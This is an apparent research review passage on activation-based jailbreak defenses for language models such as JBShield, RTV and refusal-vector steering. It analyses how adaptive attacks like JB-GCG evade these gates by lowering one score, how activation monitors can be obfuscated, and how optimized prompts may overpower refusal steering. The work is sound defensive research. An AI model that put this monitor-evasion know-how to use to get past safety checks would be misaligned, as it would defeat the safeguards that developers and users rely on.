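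JBShield flags a prompt only when it scores high on both the toxic and jailbreak directions. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic direction, and the model will usually refuse it unaided. Harmless text inside a role-play template should score high only on the jailbreak direction, and the model should answer it. Zhang and colleagues tested the second case with 850 prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak templates, after replacing the harmful content with benign content. JBShield wrongly flagged only 57 of them on Llama 3 8B, but 692 on Mistral-7B and 686 on Vicuna-13B. The team calls this a slight decline, which considerably understates an error rate of about 81% on the latter two models.

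JBShield also has a mitigation step that steers the model by adding $v_t$ to the activations at one layer and subtracting $v_j$ at the other, each scaled by the average gap between the two kinds of prompt along that direction. Zhang and colleagues say that mitigation runs only after JBShield detects a jailbreak, but *Revisiting JBShield* describes two independent edits, where a high toxic score triggers the addition and a high jailbreak score triggers the subtraction. A prompt that gets one score under its threshold would escape both edits in the first version but only one in the second.

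Zhang and colleagues report that mitigation reduced the average attack success rate of nine attacks on five models from 61% to 2%. For GCG and four other methods, they generated new prompts against the defended model. They then modified three attacks to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and generated 50 prompts per attack for each model. All three had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. The highest rates on the other models were 14% for the GCG version on Mistral-7B and 18% for the AutoDAN version on Vicuna-7B. In the text, they report an average of 0.4% for the AutoDAN version, but their figures for the five models average 3.6%.

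### The attacker needs to lower only one score

Zhang and colleagues did not describe the loss function behind their adaptive test in detail. Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar found no public implementation, so they built their own attacks for *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). They tested Llama 3 8B, where the reported ASR was 0%, on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each search ran for up to 600 rounds. An attempt counted as a success only if a separate judge model rated the answer harmful and the gate had not fired.

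The attack searched for suffixes that changed the model's activations, instead of using GCG's usual goal of making the model open with an agreeable phrase. The table shows the results for each target. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of suffixes produced by the search that succeeded. Most runs produced slightly fewer than 100 suffixes.

| What the search tried to lower | Toxic score over threshold | Jailbreak score over threshold | ASR against the gate |
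|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the refusal direction | 93–98% | 100% | 1–6% |
| Jailbreak score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both scores, weighted equally | 72–73% | 27–28% | 13–14% |
| Toxic score | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refusal alignment and toxic score | 0–1% | 100% | 41–53% |

The first row shows that JBShield is better than a test of the refusal direction alone. The suffixes suppressed refusal, but the toxic score stayed high and the gate caught nearly all of them. The final attack, JB-GCG, is in the last row. It averaged 46.2% over five configurations and reached 53.4% at best, against the 0% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. It needed only about 40 rounds of search per prompt.

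The rows in between show why requiring both scores to be high is a weakness: an attacker can lower whichever one is easier or more useful to lower. Lowering the jailbreak score did not help. The search got it under its threshold within a few rounds, but the result resembled a plain harmful request and the model refused it. Lowering the toxic score keeps the gate from firing and also seems to make the model more willing to answer. Half of the suffixes that defeated the gate this way produced harmful answers, although that search did not reward harmful answers.

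The search did much worse when it tried to lower both scores, and changes that lowered one tended to raise the other. An attacker would have to lower both to get past an OR gate, which fires if either score is high. These searches don't show how well an OR gate would resist attack, because they stopped as soon as the AND gate failed to fire. An OR gate would also fire on harmless text in jailbreak-style templates, which the AND gate is meant to prevent.

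Derya and Sunar conclude that an attack on JBShield needs both refusal suppression and evasion, but their counts give weaker support for the need for refusal suppression. The search on the toxic score alone succeeded with 50% of 94 suffixes, and the best JB-GCG run succeeded with 53.4% of 88. Both come to 47 of the original 100 requests, so evading the gate accounted for most of the attack's success.

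JBShield's mitigation step reduced JB-GCG's ASR to between 23.5% and 30.7% across the five configurations. The drop is consistent with the two edits being independent, since the jailbreak score was still high and would still have triggered the subtraction. Recalibrating JBShield didn't help. With 10 to 50 calibration prompts of each kind, JB-GCG reached 43.6–64.1% ASR against the gate, and the highest ASR came at 40 of each.

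This is thorough evidence about one small model from 2024 and one family of attacks. There is a little evidence from other models and attacks. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula et al., 2025) reports that a combination of GCG and PAIR, not designed to defeat JBShield, had a 37% success rate against it on Vicuna-7B but 0% on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Would checking several layers be harder to evade?

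JB-GCG adjusts the activation at the layer where it searches, and later layers process the result further. Derya and Sunar found that at layer 18, the alignment of its prompts with the refusal direction was near zero, between the values for harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, the last, the alignment had drifted toward the harmful values. Ordinary harmless and harmful prompts each stayed on one side throughout.

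Their replacement defense, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for such mismatches. For each prompt, it computes the cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 and at the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers called a fingerprint, $f$. The team collected fingerprints for 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and found the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each group. RTV measures how far a new fingerprint lies from a group with the Mahalanobis distance:

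$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}$$

This is ordinary distance corrected for how much the group varies in each direction, so a small deviation counts for more in directions where the group's members are nearly identical. RTV computes the distance $d_+$ to the harmless group and $d_-$ to the harmful group. If the smaller of the two is above a threshold, RTV flags the prompt because it resembles neither ordinary harmless prompts nor ordinary harmful ones. Unlike JBShield, RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

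RTV separated JB-GCG prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a random attack prompt scored higher than a random ordinary prompt 99% of the time. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts. At 1%, it caught 133, or 81%. The 1% result is more relevant to a busy service, because a 5% false alarm rate would flag 50,000 of every million ordinary messages.

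The detector did worse on some older attacks that did not target it. It detected 88% of GCG prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 98% and 97% for JBShield. It detected only 58% of PAIR prompts, which are fluent requests with fingerprints close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield has an advantage in this comparison because it is calibrated on examples of each attack it has to detect.

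Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its settings. The original JB-GCG scored 0%. A version whose loss included the distance to the harmless group scored 4%, and one that also suppressed refusal at layer 32 scored 7%. Both needed about 13 times as many search rounds as JB-GCG needed against JBShield. Derya and Sunar argue that RTV removes the AND gate's weakness because an attacker has to match all 15 numbers together.

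There are three reasons to doubt that argument. One is that RTV still contains an AND. The smaller of two distances is above the threshold exactly when both are:

$$\min(d_+, d_-) > T \iff d_+ > T \ \text{and}\ d_- > T$$

So an attacker can again choose which condition to defeat, by imitating either harmless prompts or plainly harmful ones. The team's attacks only imitated harmless prompts, and the team does not report trying the alternative. Imitating plainly harmful prompts may be useless, because the model usually refuses prompts that look plainly harmful. Lowering the jailbreak score was useless against JBShield for the same reason.

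Derya and Sunar's explanation for why the attack struggled is also hard to follow. They say that suppressing refusal pushes the activation away from the harmless profile at layer 18, so the attacker's two goals conflict. But the refusal direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, so an activation with less of it should be closer to the harmless average. A conflict in the later layers is more plausible, because JB-GCG's prompts drifted back there.

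The most serious doubt is about the attack itself. Its loss function, as printed, is

$$-\cos(r_{18}, h_{18}) + \frac{\lambda}{d_+^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A search that minimizes this loss makes the second term small, and the second term is small when $d_+$ is *large*. The attack would therefore push fingerprints away from the harmless group, the opposite of what the team intended. The pilot results fit this reading, since the smallest of the five weights $\lambda$ they tried, 0.1, gave the highest ASR. At that weight the term hardly matters in either direction. For a typical JB-GCG prompt, whose distance is about 7 or more, it adds at most 0.002 to the loss, while the cosine term can range from −1 to 1.

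The reversed sign could be a misprint. The paper also prints the loss for the gate-only attacks on JBShield with its signs reversed, and those attacks clearly lowered the scores. Derya and Sunar say they will release their code after peer review, which should settle the question. Until then, 7% could be a fair measure of RTV's robustness or the result of an attack that optimized in the wrong direction.

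### What a defense's designers can establish by attacking it

Designers who break their own defense show conclusively that it is vulnerable, as Zhang and colleagues did with JBShield when their attack succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna-7B. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because it tests only one attack, with one set of choices and one budget. Zero successes in 50 attempts on Llama 3 8B suggest that this particular attack succeeds less than about 6% of the time, but they are very little evidence about how an attack with a different loss function would do.

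Two teams attacked JBShield with similar aims but got very different results. Its designers, Zhang and colleagues, tried to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and their attack had a 0% success rate. The other team's attack, JB-GCG, reached up to 53.4%, and its successful prompts had a low toxic score and a high jailbreak score. The designers had identified the right weakness, so the gap must come from how they carried out the search, but they did not publish enough detail for anyone to find the cause.

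The main way to make a failed attack more informative is to check that the attack works at all. Derya and Sunar did this with JBShield. They first ran a gate-only search, which lowered the toxic score for 94 of 100 requests. This showed that their optimizer could evade the gate before they added the goal of producing harmful answers. They report no equivalent run against RTV. A search that only tried to imitate the harmless fingerprint would show whether imitation is difficult by itself or only when the attack must also jailbreak the model.

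The search budget needs the same kind of check. The searches against RTV averaged 515 to 526 rounds out of a maximum of 600, so most ran out of rounds. Derya and Sunar point out that the successful searches finished much sooner, after 181 rounds on average for the stronger attack, and infer that the attacks could not have succeeded on the remaining prompts. Running a sample of the failed searches for several thousand rounds would test that inference.

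## Why can a model comply while its activations look harmless?

JB-GCG's successful prompts kept JBShield's toxic score under its threshold and still got harmful answers from Llama 3 8B. Any defense that, like JBShield, screens requests by scoring activations assumes that a model can't give a harmful answer unless its activations show that the request is harmful. If that assumption is false, a better score will have limited benefit.

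### The assumption behind a gate

Take a gate that fires when the activation's component along a condition vector $c$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It catches every jailbreak if

$$\text{the model gives a harmful answer} \implies c^\top h > \theta$$

The argument for gating on $c$ is that a model has to work out what a request is asking before it can answer. If the result always shows up along $c$, any prompt that conveys a harmful request well enough to get a harmful answer will also have a large component along $c$ and trigger the gate.

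Latent-space defenses are vulnerable because a model can understand a request without classifying it as harmful. For example, it can explain how a lock works without representing the question as one about burglary.

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal, but this doesn't support the assumption, because that direction must be weak for a model to give a harmful answer. If models used the same direction to represent harm, any prompt that suppressed refusal would also erase the signal that the gate checks. So a gate needs harm and refusal to be represented separately, and the harm signal to stay high while the attacker suppresses refusal. There is good evidence that harm and refusal are at least partly separate, but the harm signal doesn't always stay high.

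### Where a model registers harm and where it decides to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered and harmless requests that they refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the chat template that follows it. At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests that it answered were grouped with harmless requests that it answered.

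Subtracting average activations at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse nearly all of them, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two directions. A further test appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers from "No" toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

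This shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm, because that direction pushes the model toward "No", which was already the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues also built a gate, Latent Guard, from the activations at the end of the request. It flags a request if, averaged over the layers, those activations are closer to the mean for harmful requests than to the mean for harmless ones. The table shows the share it flagged among prompts that had already got past each model's refusals.

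| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

GCG suffixes suppressed refusal but left the harm signal almost intact, which is the case a gate is designed to catch. Persuasion prompts, which rephrase a harmful request to talk the model into answering, often lowered the harm signal too, and Latent Guard missed between 25% and 58% of them. It also missed over 40% of the plain harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered, even though no prompt in any of these three groups was written to fool it.

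Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because Zhao and colleagues judged acceptance by looking for refusal phrases and didn't check whether the reply was harmful. Rewriting a request to make it persuasive can also make it milder, and a gate should let a mild request through. The table therefore probably overstates how often the models gave a harmful answer while their activations looked harmless, but this is unlikely to explain every miss.

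### Two other attempts to separate them

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with Mistral 7B. They switched off the attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) that matter most for refusal. The difference that remained between activations on malicious and benign prompts gave them a "recognition axis". To get an "execution axis", they measured how much switching off the heads changed the activations on malicious prompts, then subtracted the change on benign ones.

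The two axes had a cosine similarity of about −0.9 in early layers and were little more related than random vectors in deep layers. Wu and colleagues interpret the early layers as a reflex in which recognizing harm shuts down the answer, but such a reflex should make the axes point the same way. The choice of layer matters for a gate. On some models CAST reads a very early layer, where the two signals may not yet be separate.

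The paper then tests whether a model can treat a prompt as malicious without refusing it, by steering models along the recognition axis on 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama 3.1 interpreted the prompt as malicious 42% of the time, and 90.5% of those replies gave harmful content with a warning. Mistral and Qwen2.5 made that interpretation more often (74% and 96%), but refused in about 93–94% of those cases. The paper claims that recognition and refusal are separable in general, but this test supports the claim for only one of the three models. The Mistral and Qwen2.5 results are reassuring for defenders, because in those models a strong harm signal still mostly leads to refusal.

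In *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, Zhang and Sun (2026) weakened the refusal and harm directions in Llama 2 7B, separately and together. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests released with GCG, the ASR was 1.3% with only the refusal direction weakened, 11.3% with only the harm direction weakened, and 96.0% with both. On HarmBench, however, weakening the refusal direction alone reached 73.0%, compared with 92% for both, although Zhang and Sun conclude that editing a single direction is ineffective.

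The two directions are also less separate than their names suggest. Both come from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and they differ mainly in how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. Reversing the order of the two edits cut the ASR to 2.1%. The order would make no difference if the directions were perpendicular, so they must overlap. Because the attacker here edits activations, the experiment shows which internal states lead to harmful answers, but not whether a prompt can produce those states.

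### How many directions control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by averaging activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses gradients to search for any vector that makes a model refuse when added and answer harmful requests when removed, without changing its replies to harmless requests. The paper then extends the search to cones of such vectors, where a cone is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with nonnegative weights.

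Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and checked each cone by testing 256 random vectors from it. The weakest vectors became less effective at controlling refusal as the cones gained dimensions, so a five-dimensional cone contains some poor refusal directions. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

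Perpendicular directions can still interact. In one experiment, deleting one of two perpendicular refusal directions also reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. A stricter test therefore counts two directions as independent only if deleting either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test, although each additional one worked less well than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, deleting at least four of them at once produced more jailbreaks than deleting the ordinary refusal direction.

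Adversarial text can weaken at least one of these independent directions. When GCG was given an extra term that rewarded suffixes for weakening one, it found suffixes that did so and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction outright. The search also kept GCG's usual objective, so the suffixes may have worked partly through the ordinary refusal direction too.

There is also evidence that one direction accounts for most refusal of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) found that steering along any of 11 refusal directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Deleting the safety-related direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse. The refusals that remained, at rates of roughly 30–50%, were for requests that were incomplete or beyond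 the model's abilities. Despite its title, the paper gives little reason to think that refusing harmful requests takes many directions.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and measured how this changed the success of a simple jailbreak. In five of the models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on jailbreak success. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained 2%.

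Li and colleagues show that most arbitrary steering vectors affect refusal mainly through one direction. This is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' results, because an attacker searches for the vectors that don't.

### What a one-direction gate misses

Suppose a gate fires when the harm component exceeds 4 and the unsteered model refuses when the refusal component exceeds 2 (both numbers are invented).

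| Prompt | Harm | Refusal | Gate | Unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 0 | Silent | Answers |
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 5 | Fires | Refuses |
| Jailbreak that suppresses refusal only | 6 | 1 | Fires | Answers |
| Jailbreak that lowers both | 3 | 1 | Silent | Answers |

The gate helps with the third prompt, which the model would otherwise answer. Most of the GCG suffixes in Zhao and colleagues' test were of this kind. The last prompt defeats the gate, and such a prompt is geometrically possible when the two components can move separately. If refusal also depends on several directions, the attacker has more than one way to suppress it. The content of the answer depends on the rest of the activation, thousands of numbers that the gate doesn't check.

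In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) took harmful prompts that Vicuna-7B almost always refuses and shifted the model's activations in random directions. The defense success rate started above 99% and fell as the shift grew, at every layer they showed. Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any fixed direction. A shift of 20 units would therefore change the harm component by only about 0.3, so a model can stop refusing while its harm component barely moves. However, large random shifts can also garble a model's output, so some of the drop may reflect nonsense instead of harmful answers. Attackers also can't use a prompt to push activations in whatever direction they choose.

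Steering can also push harmful prompts past a gate when the developer means no harm. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, steering Llama 3 8B toward compliance raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. In a two-dimensional t-SNE map of late-layer activations, 60.8% of the steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of the boundary, though this percentage is rough because t-SNE distorts large distances. If a gate's score is $w^\top h$, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w^\top v$. A service that steers for style before the layer its gate reads should therefore recalibrate the threshold with that steering on.

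### Do successful jailbreaks leave their own signature?

A jailbreak that looks harmless along one direction may look unusual along others. Gao and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they used too few prompts. With 60 prompts of each type, jailbreak activations in Vicuna-7B appeared to align with harmless ones, but with 500 they separated from both harmless and plain harmful ones. In the full analysis of 32,507 prompts and seven jailbreak methods, jailbreaks formed their own regions, most distinctly in the early and middle layers. Plain harmful and harmless prompts overlapped so much in most layers that no linear boundary could separate them. This suggests checking whether an activation falls in a known region instead of thresholding one component.

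Other work suggests the same. In vision-language models, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* found that successful jailbreaks were separable from both harmless and refused inputs, and that they fell on the harmful side along the axis of greatest variation. *Revisiting JBShield* found a mismatch between layers for jailbreaks but not for ordinary prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts in early layers, but its data was mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, so its classifier may have partly learned the style of those prompts.

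The signature may not carry over from one attack to another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) on nine types of jailbreak and tested them on a tenth. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing. A detector may also separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts less well when the harmless prompts touch on sensitive topics. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found this with a detector based on how the model's uncertainty changes across layers.

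In most of these studies, the attackers did not try to hide the signature. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that attackers who do try can get past many kinds of activation monitor, and that activations that evade these monitors seem to be widespread.

### Is harmless-looking compliance common or rare?

Researchers could test whether harmless-looking compliance is confined to a few regions of activation space by attacking gates that read increasing numbers of directions, say 1, 5 and 50, with the same search budget each time. Each gate would need the same false-alarm rate on harmless prompts about sensitive topics, since a gate tuned on recipes and homework questions would look better than it is. If the attacker's success fell quickly as directions were added, the regions would be few enough for a defender to cover. If it hardly fell, adding directions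 would be a poor defense. The test should include large models, because Wollschläger and colleagues found more refusal directions in larger models and most of the evidence so far comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

A search of this kind should score the quality of the answers as well as their harmfulness. A prompt disguised well enough to pass the gate may leave the model with a poorer grasp of the task. That would matter little for a request an encyclopedia could answer, but it could make evasion useless for a hard technical one. Researchers could test this safely by building a gate that blocks a harmless subject, such as competition mathematics, and checking whether prompts that pass it still get correct solutions.

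## Can an optimized prompt overpower a fixed refusal vector?

A developer worried about evasion can drop the gate and add the same refusal vector to every input. The attacker then has no check to avoid, but needs text that makes the model comply despite the push toward refusal. The difficulty depends on how strongly the developer can push, which is limited because the vector also affects responses to harmless prompts.

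### A model with one number

Suppose that a single number, the refusal margin $m$, decides whether a model refuses. It refuses when $m$ is positive and answers when $m$ is negative. Suppose also that the margin is a linear function of the activation, with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$m(h) = w^\top h + b, \qquad m(h + \alpha r) = m(h) + \alpha\, w^\top r$$

Steering then raises every prompt's margin by the same amount, $s = \alpha\, w^\top r$. The table uses invented numbers. An "attack worth 4" means added text that lowers the margin by 4.

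| Prompt | No steering | Steering with $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | −4, answers | −1, answers |
| Harmful request | +2, refuses | +5, refuses |
| Harmful request, attack worth 4 | −2, answers | +1, refuses |
| Harmful request, attack worth 6 | −4, answers | −1, answers |

The attacker has to lower the margin by more than 2 without steering and by more than 5 with it, so the vector stops an attack that used to work. The developer can raise $s$ further, but the harmless question's margin reaches zero at $s = 4$, and above 4 the model refuses it. Every usable $s$ is therefore below 4, which keeps the harmful request's margin below +6. An attack that lowers the margin by 6 or more defeats steering at every usable $s$.

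The gap between the harmful and harmless prompts before steering is 6. A fixed vector moves both by the same amount, so it can't widen the gap. At best, it forces the attacker to close the whole gap. Making a gate more sensitive has the same limit, for the same reason.

In this model, adding a constant to every margin doesn't change which suffix gives the lowest one, so a defense-unaware attacker is searching for the same suffix as one who knows about the steering. They differ in when they stop. A search on the unsteered model that quits at its first success may end at a margin of −0.5, which a shift of 3 easily reverses. If the search had continued, it might have found a suffix that survived the shift. Low success rates for suffixes made without steering could therefore partly reflect searches that stopped early.

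### How much steering can harmless prompts take?

Some evidence suggests that steering acts as a constant shift. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log-odds that a language model adopts a concept (the logarithm of the probability that it does, divided by the probability that it doesn't). In this account, the prompt supplies evidence and steering adds a constant proportional to the steering strength. The measured behavior followed the S-shaped curve that the account predicts. The experiments concerned personas, so applying the result to refusal is an extrapolation.

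If the refusal margin is a log-odds, a cap of 4 is too high. The model refuses a harmless prompt about 2% of the time at a margin of −4, and about 27% of the time at −1. A developer who tolerates a 5% refusal rate on that prompt could add only about 1.1 to the margin. The harmful request would then have a margin of about +3.1, and an attack that lowered it by 3.1 would succeed about half the time.

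*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction to Qwen3 8B made it refuse more jailbreaks as the steering strength rose. False refusals of benign prompts stayed near zero at moderate strengths, then reached about 21% at the highest. The paper takes this as a sign that the direction distinguishes jailbreaks from benign inputs. But a direction that pushes all prompts equally toward refusal would give the same result if jailbreaks start close to the refusal boundary and benign prompts start far from it, which is probably true of successful jailbreaks and ordinary questions.

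*AlphaSteer* tested much stronger steering by adding a plain refusal vector to every input, as a baseline for its own method. The jailbreaks in the table are ready-made prompts from seven published methods. XSTest is a set of 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked, without / with vector | XSTest questions answered, without / with vector | GSM8K problems solved, without / with vector |
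|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% / 100% | 92.4% / 4.0% | 81% / 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% / 100% | 97.2% / 71.6% | 96% / 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% / 99.4% | 82.0% / 6.0% | 79% / 0% |

On Llama and Gemma, the vector is far stronger than the usable limit, at least for harmless questions that sound unsafe. These questions presumably start closer to the refusal boundary than a recipe request does, so the limit depends on which harmless prompts the developer is willing to have refused. The margin model also leaves out the loss of ability seen in Qwen, which still tried to answer most XSTest questions but solved almost no math problems. A developer who counted only Qwen's refusals would overestimate how much steering it can tolerate.

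The strength needed to block an attack also varies widely between attacks. *AlphaSteer* illustrates this because it adds roughly the plain refusal vector on harmful prompts and reports results at different strengths. On prompts from AdvPrompter, which uses a second language model to write suffixes, the defense success rate rose from 61% without steering to 99% at a strength of 0.1. For one version of FlipAttack, which disguises requests by flipping characters or words, the rate was 0% at 0.3, 2% at 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the method's default on this model. At 0.4, this attack would have succeeded almost every time, even though it wasn't designed to beat the defense. A margin crossing zero would produce this kind of sharp switch.

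### Where one number is not enough

The margin model leaves out at least four things, and some of them help the defender.

The first is normalization. Each part of a transformer layer rescales an activation to a standard length before using it, so a vector's influence depends on its size relative to the rest of the activation. As with CAST's similarity score, an attacker could weaken the vector's influence by lengthening the activation in other directions. A refusal vector of length 3, added to a perpendicular activation of length 10, makes up 29% of the total length. Doubling the activation's length to 20 would reduce that share to 15%.

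Russinovich tested this kind of dilution on CounterSteer, which restores each activation's original length after its edit. Lengthening the activations by 25%, the smallest increase he tried, was enough to make one type of attack work again. But the text he tried lengthened them by only about 1%, and he didn't find any that could exploit this weakness.

The model also treats steering as a single push, while most defenders add the vector at many tokens and sometimes at several layers. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt and answer. A suffix that gets the language model to start complying must therefore keep it complying while the vector pushes toward refusal at each new token. The vector also changes the activations of the suffix's tokens, so a suffix found without steering may work differently with it. But the suffix stays in the context, and the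 language model can attend to it throughout the answer. It isn't obvious whether the attacker or the defender gains more, and the total effect probably varies across prompts.

Later layers process the edited activation nonlinearly. Cheng and colleagues found that in three models, roughly 10% of the connections between components carry 85% of the steering effect. When they froze the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one, at their unsteered values, steering performance fell by only 8.83%. So the vector works mostly by changing the information that attention passes along, rather than the attention scores. With fixed scores, attention is linear apart from normalization. This gives the margin model some support, but the MLPs, which also carry much of the effect, are not linear.

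Cheng and colleagues also compared refusal vectors obtained by different methods. Some pairs had a cosine similarity as low as 0.10 but acted through largely the same connections, with an overlap of around 90% or more. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need text that produces the exact opposite of the defender's vector, because a quite different change to the activation could work through the same connections.

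An attacker can influence activations only through the prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under mild assumptions, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point has zero probability of landing on another. They also searched the whole vocabulary, token by token, for matches to steered activations in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They found none, and the closest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt.

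The proof doesn't protect a steered model, though, because it doesn't cover near-matches, and those would be enough for an attacker. Cancelling a refusal vector exactly requires one particular activation, but getting an answer requires only a negative margin, which half of the activation space in the linear model has. Other results from Mishra and colleagues suggest that attackers don't even need near-matches. When the researchers filled the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, jailbreak success rose while the activations moved further from the steered ones, so the examples and the steering produced similar behavior through different internal states.

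Their comparison of text attacks with steering attacks also shows how much a model's training matters. On Llama 3 8B, a simple text attack got past refusals on 92.8% of harmful prompts, and steering away from refusal did so on 99.0%. On a version that had been through latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb activations during training, the text attack's success rate fell to 0%, while steering still reached 91.0%. Both figures come from a check for refusal phrases. So a model that resists one simple text attack can still be easy to steer into compliance.

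### GCG against a steered model

The most direct test of an optimized prompt against a fixed refusal vector is in a short appendix to the *AlphaSteer* paper. The team ran GCG for 200 steps, with full access to the steering, against Llama 3.1 8B without steering, with a fixed refusal vector, and with *AlphaSteer*, which computes the steering vector from the activation.

| System | Defense success rate | Final attack loss |
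|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| *AlphaSteer* | 95.5% | 1.78 |

The fixed vector roughly halved an informed attacker's success rate, from 42.5% to 20.5%, but about one harmful request in five still got through. The percentages are consistent with a test on 200 prompts, although the appendix doesn't state the number.

The final loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the agreeable opening that GCG targets. If this loss is the usual average over the opening's tokens, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 28% when undefended, 21% with the fixed vector and 17% with *AlphaSteer*. A push toward refusal should produce this order, but the differences are modest. Even on the undefended model, the search left the opening far from certain.

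The paper describes the undefended model's loss as collapsing to 1.28, but the attack still failed on more than half of the prompts even without the defense. This makes it hard to learn much from the defended results. In the margin model, a search that can often lower the margin by 2 but rarely by 5 would make a shift of 3 look strong, although a longer search might reach 5. The table shows that at least 20.5% of the requests can get past this vector, but it gives no upper bound.

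Some evidence suggests that more steps would matter. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, extended a related search from 250 to 500 steps on two small undefended models. Successes rose from 6 to 7 of 22 harmful prompts on Gemma 2 2B, and from 9 to 12 on Qwen3 1.7B. These samples are tiny, but neither search had clearly stopped improving at 250 steps.

A bigger gap is that the appendix doesn't give the fixed vector's strength. In the team's main experiments, the fixed vector blocked all the ready-made GCG prompts on the same model. If both tests used the same strength, giving the attacker access raised GCG's success rate from 0% to 20.5%. The attack would also have beaten a vector so strong that the model answered only 4% of XSTest questions, which would be close to the margin model's worst case. If the team used a weaker vector in the appendix, the result may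 describe a more usable system, but the two tests aren't comparable.

A more informative experiment would run the same search at several steering strengths and report how many attacks succeeded and how many harmless prompts the model refused at each. It would also run some of the failed searches for much longer. If attack success kept falling as the strength approached the point where the model refuses too many harmless prompts, and extra steps hardly changed it, the fixed vector would be a useful defense. If success recovered with extra steps at every strength, the vector would mostly increase the compute an attacker needs.

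### Text that imitates a vector

An attacker can also try to counter a refusal vector by finding text that acts like its opposite. Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich comes closest to testing whether such text exists. It adds a steering vector to a model and records the activations at the template tokens just before the answer. It then removes the vector and uses GCG's search to find a suffix that brings the activations at those tokens as close as possible to the recorded ones. The search scores suffixes only by how closely the activations match, regardless of what the model writes.

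Akar tried this with a vector that makes a model answer in German, and with the negated refusal vector, which makes it comply with harmful requests. A separate classifier labeled the replies to harmful requests as harmful or not. The table compares the suffixes with ordinary GCG and, where Akar measured it, with the vector itself.

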